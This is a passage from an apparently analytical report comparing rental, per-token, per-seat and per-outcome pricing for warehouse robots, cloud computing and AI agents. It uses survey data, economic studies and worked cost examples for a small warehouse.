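The 64% appears to be the sum of the 36% and 28% in the table's middle column. If so, it describes companies that didn't have robots yet, and more than half of them wanted to buy the hardware. The survey had 216 respondents, but the table's percentages fit only about 25 answers per column. If each column had about 25 answers, seven companies planning to use robots preferred RaaS, as did one company that already had them.

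With so few answers, the gap between the columns could be partly due to chance. It could also exist because RaaS attracts newcomers, because existing users bought their robots before RaaS was common, or because companies interested in renting change their minds once they compare the costs.

Robot use among the survey's respondents rose from 23% in the first edition in 2022 (McCrea, 2024, *2024 Intralogistics Robotics Survey*) to 52% in the latest (Supply Chain Management Review, 2026, *Research Report*). The 2024 respondents subscribed to logistics magazines, so they were probably more interested in robots than the average warehouse manager. The rise may also be due more to better robots and a shortage of workers than to new contracts.

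Formic offers the most direct evidence that RaaS reaches new users. Farid says 70% of its customers had never had a robot before. But only 1.3% of American firms used robots in 2023, so even if the share is much higher among manufacturers, a vendor that sells to small factories will find that most of its customers are new to robots, whatever contract it offers. Formic also chooses the job and installs and maintains the robot, and some customers may have come for that help rather than for the monthly fee.

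Customers' own accounts of RaaS are rare. Superior Communications, a distributor of phone accessories, is installing 37 picking robots in Tennessee, and its chief executive told Supply Chain Dive that the RaaS option was a factor in choosing a supplier. This suggests that offering RaaS can help a supplier win business from competitors, but it doesn't show that Superior would have gone without robots if RaaS hadn't been available.

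Most of these figures come from sellers or groups with ties to the robot industry, and none isolates the effect of the contract. RaaS changes financing, installation, maintenance and risk at the same time, and only a trial that assigns contracts at random could separate their effects.

### The vendor has to finance every robot

A vendor recovers its money immediately when it sells a robot but has to wait when it rents one out. According to Dynamo's analysis of Agility's filing, the parts for one Digit cost about $150,000 and servicing costs about $15,000 a year. After the customer pays the $25,000 deployment fee, Agility still has about $140,000 tied up in each rented robot. The rent brings in $7,250 a month after servicing, so Agility needs about 19 months to recover that money. The actual wait is longer because these figures leave out factory labor, engineering and interest.

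| | Agility receives | Agility spends | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer rents for 1 year | $127,000 | $180,000 | −$53,000 |
| Customer rents for 2 years | $229,000 | $195,000 | $34,000 |
| Customer rents for 3 years | $331,000 | $210,000 | $121,000 |
| Customer rents for 5 years | $535,000 | $240,000 | $295,000 |
| Customer buys, with 5 years of service | $400,000 | $240,000 | $160,000 |

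Dynamo names customers leaving at year three as a risk. As the table shows, Agility earns less from a three-year rental than from a sale unless it finds another customer for the robot. For the same reason, a vendor would resist a contract that lets the customer leave after a year, though that term makes renting safest for the customer.

Fast growth makes the shortage of cash worse. A fleet of 1,000 rented robots would bring in $87 million a year after servicing. Adding another 1,000 over the next year would tie up $140 million, and the new robots would return only about $44 million that year. Agility would be almost $10 million short, even before paying its engineers. Crowe reports that the company plans to go from around 800 Digits in 2027 to 7,000 by 2030, which means slightly more than doubling the fleet every year. If it rented them all out at today's costs, rental income would not catch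 up with spending during those years.

Agility also raised at least $155 million less than it had forecast. EconoTimes' *Agility Robotics Starts Nasdaq Trading After $465 Million Raise* (2026) reports that the company's merger, which closed on November 4, 2026, and related financing raised about $465 million before expenses. That total would finance about 3,300 rented robots, but only if Agility spent it on nothing else.

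A vendor in this position will prefer customers with good credit, steady work and a willingness to sign for several years. Small businesses with thin margins often have none of these, so the firms with the most to gain from renting may find it hardest to get a contract. Hölzl says RobCo sees the most demand from large companies that want to keep robots off their balance sheets and from small ones that can't afford to buy. Despite this demand, vendors may not finance small companies on the same terms as large ones.

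Cheaper robots would ease the problem more than a cleverer contract would. If the parts for a Digit cost half as much and the rent stayed the same, Agility would recover its money in nine months instead of 19. Some Chinese robots already earn back their cost that quickly, at least in theory. *Renting robots, by the month* (廖, 2026) describes a household robot from the Shanghai company Futuring Robot that rents for 3,000 yuan (about $446) a month and costs more than 20,000 yuan to build. The rent covers that cost after about seven months, not counting delivery, repairs and any idle weeks.

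Futuring rents to each household for only one month at a time, so it needs about seven customers in a row to get its money back on each robot. That would be a risk for an ordinary leasing company, but in August 2026 Futuring's bookings already ran into December. Short rentals also provide more varied training data, because a robot can visit seven homes in seven months instead of staying in one. Futuring's cofounder, Louis Shen, suggested that some cheap household rentals exist mainly to collect data from real homes, which companies use to train their robots.

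A vendor may rent out a robot at a low price partly to get the data the robot collects. A business that rents one should ask what the robot records and who may use the recordings, especially if the robot will work in a care home or in a warehouse full of clients' goods. The low price may not last, because the vendor has less reason to offer it after collecting enough data.

Another way around the limit is for someone else to own the robots. Autobot Rentals, a Norwegian company, buys service robots from Chinese manufacturers and rents them to hotels. It also maps the building, connects the robots to the elevators and handles maintenance. The manufacturer gets paid at once, and Autobot has to find the capital. RobCo similarly expects partners that resell its robots to buy them, though it rents to the customers it serves directly.

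Governments can also pay part of the cost. In June 2026, two Chinese government bodies encouraged RaaS contracts that charge by use. A development zone in Beijing refunds 10% of rental costs on qualifying projects, up to 3 million yuan per company a year. A 10% refund would take $850 off Digit's monthly fee, a little over half of the $1,550 that a renter pays above the cost of an 8% loan. The vendor would still have to finance the robot.

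## What cloud computing showed about paying by use

Like robot vendors, cloud companies have to pay for the machines their customers rent. But they can rent out a server by the hour, often with no minimum term, because another customer can start using it moments after the last one stops. Businesses have rented computing this way for about 20 years, long enough for economists to study which firms it helped.

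### From a fixed cost to a variable one

A firm that wanted to try new software once had to buy a server and find someone to run it. MIT Sloan describes how, after Amazon Web Services launched in 2006, a young company could rent computing in small amounts and add more as demand grew.

Suppose a server costs $10,000, lasts four years and uses $1,500 of power and space a year, so owning it costs $4,000 a year. A cloud company rents out the same capacity for $1 an hour, or for 60 cents if the customer commits to pay for every hour of a three-year term.

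| Hours used in a year | Rent by the hour | Rent with a commitment | Own |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (a short trial) | $200 | $5,256 | $4,000 |
| 2,000 (one shift) | $2,000 | $5,256 | $4,000 |
| 8,760 (all the time) | $8,760 | $5,256 | $4,000 |

Renting a server by the hour reduces how much a firm loses if a project fails. A firm that pays $1 an hour and drops the software after 200 hours has lost $200 and some staff time. If it had bought the server, it would still need to find another use for it or sell it.

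Cheaper failure also changed what investors funded. *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* (Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2018) found that venture capitalists began giving small sums to more startups and abandoning more of them. A larger share of the money went to ideas that a startup could test quickly and cheaply, and a smaller share to complex technologies, where a first experiment costs more and reveals less. Robots seem closer to these complex technologies.

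### Young British firms grew faster

Firms that adopt the cloud may be growing anyway, so comparing them with other firms can overstate the cloud's effect on growth. DeStefano, Kneller and Timmis, in *Cloud Computing and Firm Growth*, addressed this by using the rollout of fiber broadband in Britain between 2009 and 2014. Fiber made uploads much faster, which made cloud services more practical, but the speed advantage faded about a kilometer from the telephone exchange. Some exchanges have stood in the same place since the 19th century, so a firm's distance from one had little to do with its plans for the cloud.

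The economists followed 8,251 firms, using data for 2008, 2013 and 2015. They left out firms that moved or that started after 2008, when the rollout was announced. Fiber at the local exchange made a firm about 10 percentage points more likely to use the cloud, and this effect shrank by about 3 points for each kilometer between the firm and the exchange.

| Estimated effect of adopting the cloud | Firms up to 10 years old in 2008 | Older firms |
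|---|---|---|
| Employment | 14.3% higher each year | No clear effect |
| Sales | 15.9% higher each year | No clear effect |
| IT investment per employee, whole period | No clear effect | 48% lower |

The last row comes from a simpler comparison of adopters with other firms, though the economists report that the broadband method gives similar results.

Older firms cut their IT investment by almost half but didn't grow, while young firms grew with no clear drop in investment. This suggests that young firms gained mainly by using technology they would otherwise have gone without, rather than by saving money on servers.

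The growth estimates are probably too high for a typical firm. At 14.3% a year, a firm would have about two and a half times as many employees after seven years as it would have had without the cloud. The margin of error runs from about 5% to 25% a year, and a simple comparison of adopters with other firms gives about 5%. The broadband method measures the effect only on firms that adopted because fiber arrived, and these firms may have had the most to gain.

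Fiber could also have helped firms in other ways, such as by making online selling easier, but DeStefano and colleagues found little sign that it increased online sales or the use of other business software. Employment also didn't rise at firms more than a kilometer from an exchange. These results make it more likely that the cloud caused some of the growth, though how much is uncertain.

The gains were smaller in industries that tend to have thin margins. Young firms' employment grew by an extra 9.5% a year in industries that do less research and development, compared with an extra 20.3% in those that do the most. Restaurants and warehouses almost certainly belong to the group that does less. The study didn't cover farms.

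Evidence from Germany is less clear about whether renting replaces buying. Duso and Schiersch (2025), in *Let's Switch to the Cloud*, studied German firms in 2014 and 2016. In an earlier version, they found that cloud use had no effect on IT investment in any sector, though it raised output per worker in manufacturing and in information and communication services. Niebel and Schomburg (2024), in *Cloud computing ICT investments and productivity*, call the evidence on this question scarce and mixed. In the British tax study described earlier, firms with a tax break for buying servers used the cloud less, which supports the idea that firms treat renting and buying as substitutes.

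### Renting helped American factories facing uncertainty

*Economies Before Scale* (Jin and McElheran, 2025) compared rented and owned IT in about 26,000 American factories a year from 2006 to 2014. It measured rented IT as spending on data processing, storage and other computer services, and owned IT as the value of a factory's computers after depreciation. The table shows the effect of doubling each one, calculated from the paper's estimates.

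| | Factories up to 5 years old | Older factories |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as much rented IT: sales from the same inputs | 0.5% higher | No clear effect |
| Twice as much owned IT: sales from the same inputs | 0.8% higher | 0.8% higher |
| Twice as much rented IT: risk of closing | 3.4% lower | 2.2% lower |
| Twice as much owned IT: risk of closing | 3.2% higher | 7% lower |

The effects on survival are modest. Doubling rented IT would lower the average closure rate of young factories from 14.7% to about 14.2%, and this estimate is only marginally distinguishable from chance.

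The benefit of renting IT shrank as businesses aged, and by 11 years it was too small to detect. Owning IT helped most at around 18 to 20 years. Jin and McElheran argue that a young business needs flexibility because it doesn't yet know how much it will sell, while an established one gains more from equipment and skills built around its own work.

Several results support this explanation. Young factories gained more from rented IT in industries with volatile demand, where even older factories gained. New factories that an existing company had opened in an unfamiliar industry also gained. Factories in low-margin industries gained no more than others, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that renting mainly helps firms short of money.

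A thin margin alone may therefore be a poor reason to pay by use. A contract warehouse that could lose its main client next year has a better reason, but a grocery warehouse with the same volume every week might do better to own its robots.

The study can't separate cloud services from older kinds of outsourcing. The cloud may still explain the gains for young factories, which appeared only after 2009, when cloud services were becoming widely available to businesses. Factories also chose how much to rent, and the economists tried several corrections for this but had no experiment.

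### Large firms adopted faster

In Europe, large firms moved to the cloud before small ones. Eurostat's *Cloud computing services used by more than one out of four enterprises* (2018) reports that the share of firms buying cloud services rose by 21 percentage points among large firms between 2014 and 2018, but by only 6 points among small ones. This suggests that high upfront costs were not the main thing keeping small firms from using computing. The table combines those figures with data from Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026), the Central Statistical Bureau of Latvia, and *Digitalization and cloud computing for all firms and single-unit firms* from NCSES, an American government statistics agency.

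| Place and year | Smaller firms using the cloud | Large firms using the cloud |
|---|---|---|
| EU, 2014 | 17% (10 to 49 employees) | 35% (250 or more) |
| EU, 2018 | 23% (10 to 49) | 56% (250 or more) |
| EU, 2025 | 52% (10 to 249) | 85% (250 or more) |
| Latvia, 2025 | 40% (10 to 49) | 83% (250 or more) |
| US, 2017 survey | 41% (1 to 4) | 55% (1,000 or more) |

Small firms may now be catching up. In Latvia, their use of paid cloud services rose by 8.2 percentage points between 2023 and 2025, compared with 3.7 for large firms, though most large firms already used them.

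Young firms weren't early adopters either, despite gaining the most. In the British data, 17% of them used the cloud, compared with 24% of older firms. It is less certain whether small firms gain more than large ones of the same age. *Scaling Up to the Cloud* (2024), a study of French firms, notes that there is little evidence on this.

Low-margin sectors were also slow to adopt cloud computing. According to Interoperable Europe, a European Commission website, 45% of information and communication firms and 27% of professional and scientific firms used the cloud in 2014. In every other sector, the share was between 14% and 20%.

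Lack of knowledge was a bigger obstacle to buying cloud services than price, and paying by the hour does little to help managers who don't know what to rent. Of the Norwegian firms that bought no cloud services in 2014, 37% said they didn't know enough about them and 20% cited high cost (Statistics Norway, 2014).

These adoption figures are also weaker evidence about paying by use than they seem, because Eurostat counts services that charge per user as well as those that charge for the capacity used. EUbusiness' *53pct of EU enterprises used paid cloud services in 2025* reports that 85.2% of European cloud customers buy email, while only 28.2%, or about 15% of all firms, buy computing power. Much of the cloud adoption in these surveys is therefore closer to a per-user subscription than to renting a server by the hour.

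### How the fixed cost comes back

Paying by use can produce unwelcome bills. At $1 an hour, a test server left on by mistake costs $8,760 over a year, more than twice the cost of owning it. Among French firms that bought cloud services in 2014, 37% said high costs limited their use, according to Insee's *Slow emergence of cloud computing in companies in 2014*. AI customers now face similarly unexpected bills for the tokens they use.

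To lower the bill, a customer can commit to a certain amount of use or spending, usually for one or three years, in return for a discount. The large cloud companies all offer such deals. The customer then pays whether or not it uses the capacity, so the variable cost becomes a fixed one again. In general:

> Share of committed hours a customer must use to save money = 1 − discount

With the 40% discount in the server example, a commitment saves money only if the customer would otherwise rent the server for more than 60% of the year, or about 5,260 hours. A business with one shift uses 2,000 hours and would pay more than two and a half times as much under the commitment as by the hour. It also couldn't end the commitment early, and three years of payments would come to about $15,800, more than the server costs to buy.

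The discount for committing makes sense for the constant part of a firm's demand. A firm that always needs two servers and sometimes needs six could commit to two and rent the other four by the hour.

A business with steady demand can go further and buy its own machines. In its 2018 stock-market filing, the file-storage company Dropbox reported that moving most of its users' files from a rented cloud to its own equipment had cut its costs by about $75 million over two years. Dropbox stores enormous amounts of data and employs engineers who can run data centers. In the server example, owning saves only $1,256 a year compared with the commitment, which is less than the cost of 14 hours of an engineer's time at $90 an hour.

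Leaving a cloud provider can be expensive, too. A firm may have to pay to move its data and to rewrite software that depends on the provider's tools. A firm can stop an experiment cheaply in the first week, but after five years of building on the same service, it may have little choice but to accept a price increase. Buyers should ask what leaving would cost after several years as well as after the trial.

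### Why a robot isn't like a cloud server

| | Cloud server | Warehouse robot | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before useful work starts | A few minutes of setup | Delivery, installation and training at one site | Connecting the firm's data and testing the answers |
| When the customer stops | Another customer uses the capacity almost at once | The vendor must collect the robot and install it elsewhere | Another customer uses the computing, but the setup work is lost |
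| When demand doubles for a month | The customer rents more at once | The customer needs more robots and more installation | The agent handles more tasks and the bill rises |

The biggest difference from cloud computing is the price of an experiment. Even if the contract let the customer leave after a month, renting a Digit for that month on one shift would cost $33,500 at Agility's list prices, including the deployment fee, or about $200 for each hour the robot worked. The example warehouse would spend 8% of its yearly profit on one trial, so it couldn't try ten ideas and keep the best one, as a software startup can.

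The vendor also has less room to be flexible. A cloud company serves customers whose busy times differ, so it can keep its servers working when one customer cuts back. Many warehouses are busy in the same weeks before Christmas, and a vendor may not find another customer for a robot returned in January. A robot vendor therefore has more reason than a cloud company to require a minimum commitment, even from a customer that only wants a trial.

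Some robots could be rented more like cloud computing than Digit is. If a floor-cleaning robot can map a new building by itself and fits in a van, its vendor can move it cheaply and offer much shorter rentals. Lower installation costs would probably help small customers more than billing in smaller increments, since charging by the minute doesn't help a business that has already paid $25,000 for deployment.

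The value of flexibility does carry over to robots for a business that can't predict its workload, such as a warehouse opening a new site. The lesson about committed spending applies too. If a warehouse needs four robots all year and six at its peak, it should look to buy four or get them on a long contract, and rent the other two short-term.

### Why an AI agent is only partly like one

The computing behind an AI agent works much like the cloud, because the vendor can use the same chips for another customer when the agent is idle. If questions about late parcels triple in December, the example warehouse's token bill triples and then falls again in January, and the warehouse has no extra machines to install or return.

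Paying per token doesn't remove the cost of fitting the agent to the business. If the warehouse spends $20,000 connecting the agent to its order system and testing it, that equals 40 months of tokens at $500 a month. Canceling after two months would avoid future token bills but not recover the $20,000.

This may help explain why the gap between large and small firms is wider for AI than for the cloud at a similar level of overall adoption. In 2014, 19% of European firms used the cloud, including 17% of small firms and 35% of large ones. In 2025, 20% used AI, including 17% of small firms and 55% of large ones. The OECD similarly finds that firm size is a better predictor of the use of data-dependent technologies than of cloud use. Large firms usually have more data and more people who can prepare it, though they may also have more tasks that suit AI.

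Jin and McElheran distinguish widely available technology from resources specific to one firm, and the warehouse could divide its spending the same way. It can rent the model, which thousands of other businesses use, and keep its own copies of the records, instructions and test questions it prepared for the agent. It could then try a cheaper model on the same test questions without repeating all the setup work.

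## Paying for AI software by seat or by token

AI software sold by the seat is usually a finished product, with a chat window and an administrator's dashboard. A firm that buys tokens directly needs its own software to send questions and display answers.

### How each bill works

> Seat bill = number of users × monthly fee + charges for use beyond the allowance

In April 2026 OpenAI cut the price of a ChatGPT Business seat from $25 to $20 a month, according to VibeCodeHQ. OpenAI says each seat comes with a usage allowance, and customers buy credits for any use beyond it.

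> Token bill = new input × input price + repeated input × cached price + output × output price

Input is the text the model reads, and output is the text it writes. Repeated input, such as the earlier part of a conversation, is cheaper because the vendor can reuse work it has already done.

The prices below are per million tokens. They come from OpenAI's rate card for companies with token-based contracts and from Anthropic's *Pricing*, as of October and November 2026.

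| Model | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $1 | $50 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $0.20 | $40 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $0.20 | $20 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 | $0.20 | $10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $0.10 | $10 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 |

Surcharges and discounts can change these prices a lot. Haiku costs five times as much when a prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens, and OpenAI doubles its prices for fast mode. Anthropic halves its prices for work that can wait.

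Suppose the example warehouse has ten office staff who each ask an AI model 15 questions a day, 21 days a month. For each question, the model reads 3,000 tokens and writes 500. On GPT-6 Sol, each question costs 1.1 cents.

One of the ten then starts using an agent to reconcile stock records. In each run, the agent reads 2 million tokens over many steps and writes 20,000. Of the tokens it reads, 90% are repeated. Each run costs 96 cents.

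| One month's use | Ten seats at $20 | Tokens on GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Ten people ask 15 questions a day each | $200 | $35 |
| The same, and one person runs the agent ten times a day | $200, plus any use beyond the allowance | $236 |
| The same, and all ten people run it ten times a day | $200, plus any use beyond the allowance | $2,051 |

For questions alone, the seats cost almost six times as much as the tokens. They can still be the better deal, because with tokens somebody would have to build and maintain the chat software, and the $165 saved each month would pay for less than two hours of an engineer's time at $90 an hour. An employee would have to ask about 87 questions a day before the tokens cost more than the seat. On GPT-6 Astra, which costs five times as much as Sol, the threshold is 17 a day.

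### Why agents strain flat fees

A flat fee suits light, predictable use. The buyer knows the bill in advance, and staff can experiment without worrying about the cost of each question. The fees from lighter users can cover the vendor's cost of serving heavier ones, as long as no one uses vastly more than anyone else.

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* found that an agent fixing a software problem used more than a thousand times as many tokens as a chat about code, largely because at each step the agent rereads everything it has gathered.

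Suppose a vendor has 100 customers like the warehouse's office staff, each paying $20 a month, and that serving them costs the vendor the list price of the tokens they use. If they only ask questions, the vendor spends about $350 a month and takes in $2,000. Each customer who also runs the agent ten times a day adds about $200 in monthly costs, so the vendor loses money if nine or more customers do this. The vendor's real costs are probably below list price, in which case it would take more of these customers to cause a loss.

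Doubling the fee might not solve the problem. Light users, who use only $3.50 worth of tokens a month, would have the most reason to leave. If they left, the remaining customers would cost more to serve on average. Vendors have instead capped use, sold credits beyond an allowance, or started charging for every token.

### GitHub and Anthropic switch to metering

Until June 2026, subscribers to Copilot, an AI assistant for programmers sold by Microsoft's GitHub, paid a monthly fee that included a set number of requests. A quick question and a session of several hours could cost the subscriber the same. In April, GitHub (2026) announced that it had absorbed much of the rising cost and could no longer sustain this arrangement.

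Since June 1, Copilot has charged for tokens through credits worth one cent each. A Business seat still costs $19 a month but now includes $19 of credits, which a company can pool among its staff, so the fee is in effect a prepayment for tokens. Automatic code completions remain free, but users who run out of credits can no longer switch to a cheaper model, so their employer has to pay for more credits or let the work stop.

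Many customers were angry. TechSpot describes one who used 840 credits, or $8.40, on the first day while trying to be cautious. Another spent 5,000 credits, or $50, on a couple of changes to a code base. A third customer used 21% of a month's credits in a day and expected to switch to another product soon. Some users reported that their costs would rise as much as 100-fold, according to Tom's Hardware's *Github Copilot customers report up to 100-fold price hikes*.

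Others changed how they worked. The developer Henri Kinnunen used only 161 credits on a productive day by asking for small, focused changes. At that rate, a month of 21 working days would still cost about $34, well above the $19 of credits included in a Business seat. Another developer pointed out that keeping one chat going for three days means paying for the model to process the whole conversation again with every request.

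These complaints don't show how many customers left. A 100-fold increase is plausible for someone who used to get hours of work for the price of one request, but GitHub and its lighter users had been paying for most of that work. GitHub also made the change less abrupt. It gave Business customers $30 of monthly credits per seat for the first three months. By June, it had also raised the allowance on its $10 individual plan to $15, up from the $10 it announced in April.

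Anthropic has moved further toward charging by token with Claude Enterprise, its plan for larger companies. Older contracts charged a flat fee per seat that included a usage allowance. Under the new terms, described in Anthropic's *How am I billed for my Enterprise plan?*, the seat fee covers only access, and the company pays for every token. Existing customers move to these terms when they renew. Companies that sign up online can't remove seats during the year, so they have a fixed commitment as well as a variable bill. They also buy tokens in advance, and if the shared balance runs out, the whole company loses use of the service until someone buys more.

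Large customers usually negotiate in private, so there is less public evidence of how they reacted. Anthropic now shows administrators how many employees a spending limit has locked out and how many days of use they have lost that month. It probably built that feature because customers often ran into their limits. VibeCodeHQ cites an analyst, Holger Mueller, who welcomed the changes at Anthropic and OpenAI as a sign of competition that gives companies more for less. That may be true for companies with many light users, but companies with many heavy users could easily pay more.

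Pricing plans can also disappear quickly. In April OpenAI introduced seats for its coding agent, Codex, with no charge except for tokens. According to OpenAI's *Flexible pricing for the Enterprise, Edu, and Business plans*, only companies that had such a seat, or a pending invitation for one, by June 24 can still use them. A firm that budgets for a full year should check how long the vendor guarantees the terms.

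### How much the cost of one task varies

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* measured how much token use varies by having eight models attempt each of 500 real software problems four times. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all of which now have successors.

In the most extreme cases, one attempt used 30 times as many tokens as another on the same problem. On average, though, a model's most expensive attempt at a problem cost about twice as much as its cheapest, so the 30-fold gap is a poor guide to a typical month's bill.

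The cheapest of the four attempts was slightly less likely to succeed than the second cheapest, but spending more than that brought no clear improvement. In the expensive attempts, agents often opened and edited the same files repeatedly.

A problem's difficulty also predicted its cost poorly. Of the problems that experts expected a programmer to solve in under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average problem expected to take over an hour. A manager who estimates an agent's bill from how long the job would take a person will sometimes be badly wrong.

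The researchers then asked each model to inspect a problem and predict how many tokens it would need. The best correlation between predicted and actual use was 0.39, so even the best predictions accounted for only about 15% of the variation between problems. Every model tended to guess too low. The prediction cost more than twice as much as the work itself for two older Claude models, but less than 6% as much for GPT-5.2.

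An agent's estimate of a job's cost can help a manager spot jobs that are likely to be expensive, but it cannot replace a quote. Newer models may predict costs better, which a business could check by comparing a month of estimates with its bills.

### Budget risk for the example warehouse

The warehouse's parcel agent makes 5,000 attempts a month at an average of 10 cents each, so the monthly bill averages $500. Variation between attempts matters little at this volume because expensive and cheap attempts largely cancel out. Even if the cost per attempt had a standard deviation of 10 cents, as large as the average, the monthly bill would usually fall within about $15 of $500.

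A change that affects every attempt is a bigger risk. Suppose a software update makes the agent read each customer's full order history, which doubles the cost of an attempt, in December, when the number of questions triples. The bill would rise from $500 to $3,000. At a 4% margin, the warehouse would need $62,500 in sales to cover the extra $2,500. That increase is less than 1% of a year's profit, while a failed robot could cost half of it.

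Large, infrequent jobs are harder to budget for because there are too few for their costs to average out. Suppose the warehouse also has an agent do five programming jobs a month, each costing at least $10. If the most expensive attempts cost twice that, the month's bill will be between $50 and $100. A single attempt at the 30-fold extreme would cost $300.

If 20% of the parcel agent's attempts fail and they cost the same as the successful ones, $100 of its $500 bill goes to failed work. Failed attempts probably cost more than successful ones. Models generally used more tokens on the 100 software problems that none of them solved than on the 230 that all of them solved, probably in part because they couldn't detect when to stop trying. The difference was under half a million tokens per problem for GPT-5 but about 2 million for Kimi-K2, an older model related to Kimi K3.

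If a failed attempt costs twice as much as a successful one, failures account for a third of the $500 token bill. Paying by result would move that cost to the vendor, but the warehouse would still spend $2,000, four times the token bill, on staff time to fix 1,000 failures.

### The seller's temptation

Per-token pricing rewards wordiness, which can more than double the cost of an answer. If GPT-6 Sol wrote 2,000 tokens instead of 500 in reply to one of the office staff's questions, the cost would rise from 1.1 cents to 2.6 cents. OpenAI notes that setting a model to reason for longer can also raise the total cost by increasing the number of tokens, although the price per token stays the same.

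The seller also decides what counts as a token. Anthropic's newer models divide the same text into about 30% more tokens than its older ones. At an unchanged price per token, the same document would cost about 30% more to process. There may be good technical reasons for this, and Anthropic discloses the difference, but a buyer who compares only the listed prices would miss it.

A service may also be tempted to substitute a cheaper model without telling the customer. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen give the example of a user who asks an AI service to summarize medical records and can't see which model does the work. Claude Haiku 5.5 costs one-eightieth as much per token as Claude Fable 5.2, so a service that charged for Fable but ran Haiku could keep almost the entire fee. The risk is mostly with services that stand between the customer and the model's developer. A firm that buys tokens from the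 developer chooses the model by name, though it still has to trust that it gets that model.

Flat fees give vendors a similar incentive to economize. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen cite a decline in Claude Code's performance on complex engineering work. Boris Cherny, who created the Anthropic coding agent, attributed the decline to two design changes. One let the model adjust its thinking time, and the other set its default effort to medium. The economists see this as evidence that vendors profit by having their models do less. It is weak evidence of motive, because the changes were also meant to make answers faster and would have saved money for customers who paid by the token too.

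### Spending caps, audits and competition

A spending cap is the simplest protection. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen mention a student who accidentally used up a course's token budget, which a per-person limit would have prevented. Claude Enterprise lets administrators set limits for each person and for the whole company, and GitHub added budgets for individual users when it switched to metering. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT Business seats have no limit on credit use until an administrator sets one.

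Suppose ten copies of the stock agent get stuck on a Friday evening and keep working until Monday morning. If each completes six runs an hour for 64 hours, the bill is about $3,700. A limit of $50 per agent would reduce that to $500.

But a cap can also stop useful work. If the warehouse limits its parcel agent to $1,000 in December, the agent will stop around December 20, after 10,000 questions. Workers would then have to answer 500 questions a day, which would cost about $1,000 a day in wages. Running the agent would have cost $50 a day in tokens, plus about $200 in staff time to fix its failures. A tight limit makes sense for experiments, but an agent that serves customers needs a looser one, with an alert well before it reaches the limit.

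An audit can catch problems that a cap doesn't. Each month, the warehouse could run the same test questions and record the cost and the share of correct answers. A rise in tokens per question would be easy to spot, but a slightly worse model wouldn't be. If the agent normally gets 80% right, chance can move its score on 100 questions by about 8 percentage points in either direction. With 1,000 questions, the range shrinks to about 2.5 points, but each test costs $100 in tokens, and someone has to check the answers unless software can.

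Competition helps most when customers can switch easily. OpenAI and Anthropic charge the same input and output prices for their cheapest models in the table, and the same for their mid-range ones, which suggests they watch each other closely. Prices have also fallen. Anthropic lists the older Claude Opus 4.1 at $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, compared with $4 and $20 for Opus 5.5. Even with the 30% increase in token counts, processing the same text costs about 65% less with Opus 5.5. A customer's bill can still rise if its agents use more tokens than before.

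### The case for metering

Metering makes a first trial cheap. Before spending $20,000 to connect an agent to its order system, the warehouse could test a model on 200 past questions about late parcels that its staff already know the right answers to. At 10 cents a question, the tokens would cost $20, and having a worker spend 30 seconds checking each answer would add $50. Anthropic also gives new customers some free credits. If the answers are poor, the warehouse can stop and owe nothing more.

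Testing three vendors this way would cost about $210. The warehouse should compare the cost per correct answer, because a model with a lower price per token could still produce a higher bill if it uses more tokens. In the software study, Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each used an average of over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5.

Paying by the token also suits a seasonal business better than paying for seats all year. But it can discourage staff from using the software if they worry about the cost of each question, even when a question costs about a cent. The warehouse could avoid this by buying seats for its office staff and paying by the token for the parcel agent, whose use varies with the number of parcels.

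## Paying only for results

Under per-outcome pricing, the vendor bears the cost of failed attempts and has to recover it from the successful ones. Most public offers are for customer service agents. Intercom charges $0.99 for each conversation that its agent, Fin, resolves by chat or email. HubSpot, which sells marketing and customer service software, charges $0.50. In June 2026 Salesforce announced a Help Agent that costs $2 per resolution. Zendesk, which makes help-desk software, also charges by result. *Will Zendesk's Resolutions-Driven Strategy Resonate With Customers?* (Kirkpatrick, 2025) gives a 2025 starting price of $1.50, but customers now have to ask Zendesk's sales staff for a quote.

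OpenAI has begun letting some major customers pay only when its AI completes a task, according to The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works*. OpenAI hasn't announced the option, and TNW's *OpenAI has started letting some customers pay only when the AI works* describes it as limited to selected accounts, so a small warehouse or restaurant may not be able to get it.

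Per-outcome pricing is still a minority practice. Bain's *AI Pricing* finds that only about 10% of the AI sellers it studied rely on per-outcome pricing. Futurum Group's *Salesforce's Agentforce Help Agent Bets on Pay-Per-Resolution, Will Enterprises Trust the Model?* reports a 2026 survey of 830 software decision makers in which 18.7% of enterprises said they used it. The share of buyers can be higher than the share of sellers because a few large sellers can serve many buyers.

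### What counts as a result

All four companies can count a customer's silence as success.

| Vendor | Price per resolution | Silence that counts as success | What prevents the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercom | $0.99 | The customer leaves after an answer without asking for more help | The customer asks for a person, or returns to the same conversation for more help |
| HubSpot | $0.50 | 72 hours | The customer asks for a person within that time |
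| Salesforce | $2 | 2 hours in a chat, 10 minutes on a call | Negative feedback or, in most cases, a request for a person |
| Zendesk | By quote | 72 hours, if an AI model then judges the request resolved | A follow-up request, or a failed AI check |

When a company uses Fin with another vendor's help desk, the silence has to last 24 hours, according to Intercom's *Fin pricing*.

Each vendor excludes some empty conversations from billing. Intercom doesn't charge if the customer ignores a clarifying question, and Salesforce requires at least two turns of messages. According to HubSpot's *Understand the customer agent*, the company charges only if its agent has shared a source, such as a help article, or performed an action, such as resetting a password. These rules don't exclude conversations in which the customer gives up after a wrong answer. Intercom confirms that it charges when a frustrated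 customer leaves, unless Fin detects the frustration and passes the conversation to a person.

Suppose Fin charges the example warehouse for 4,000 resolutions in a month, but 400 of those customers gave up. The warehouse pays $396 for those failures, which raises the price of each real resolution from $0.99 to $1.10. If the 400 customers then phone and a worker spends four minutes on each call, the warehouse also pays $800 in staff time.

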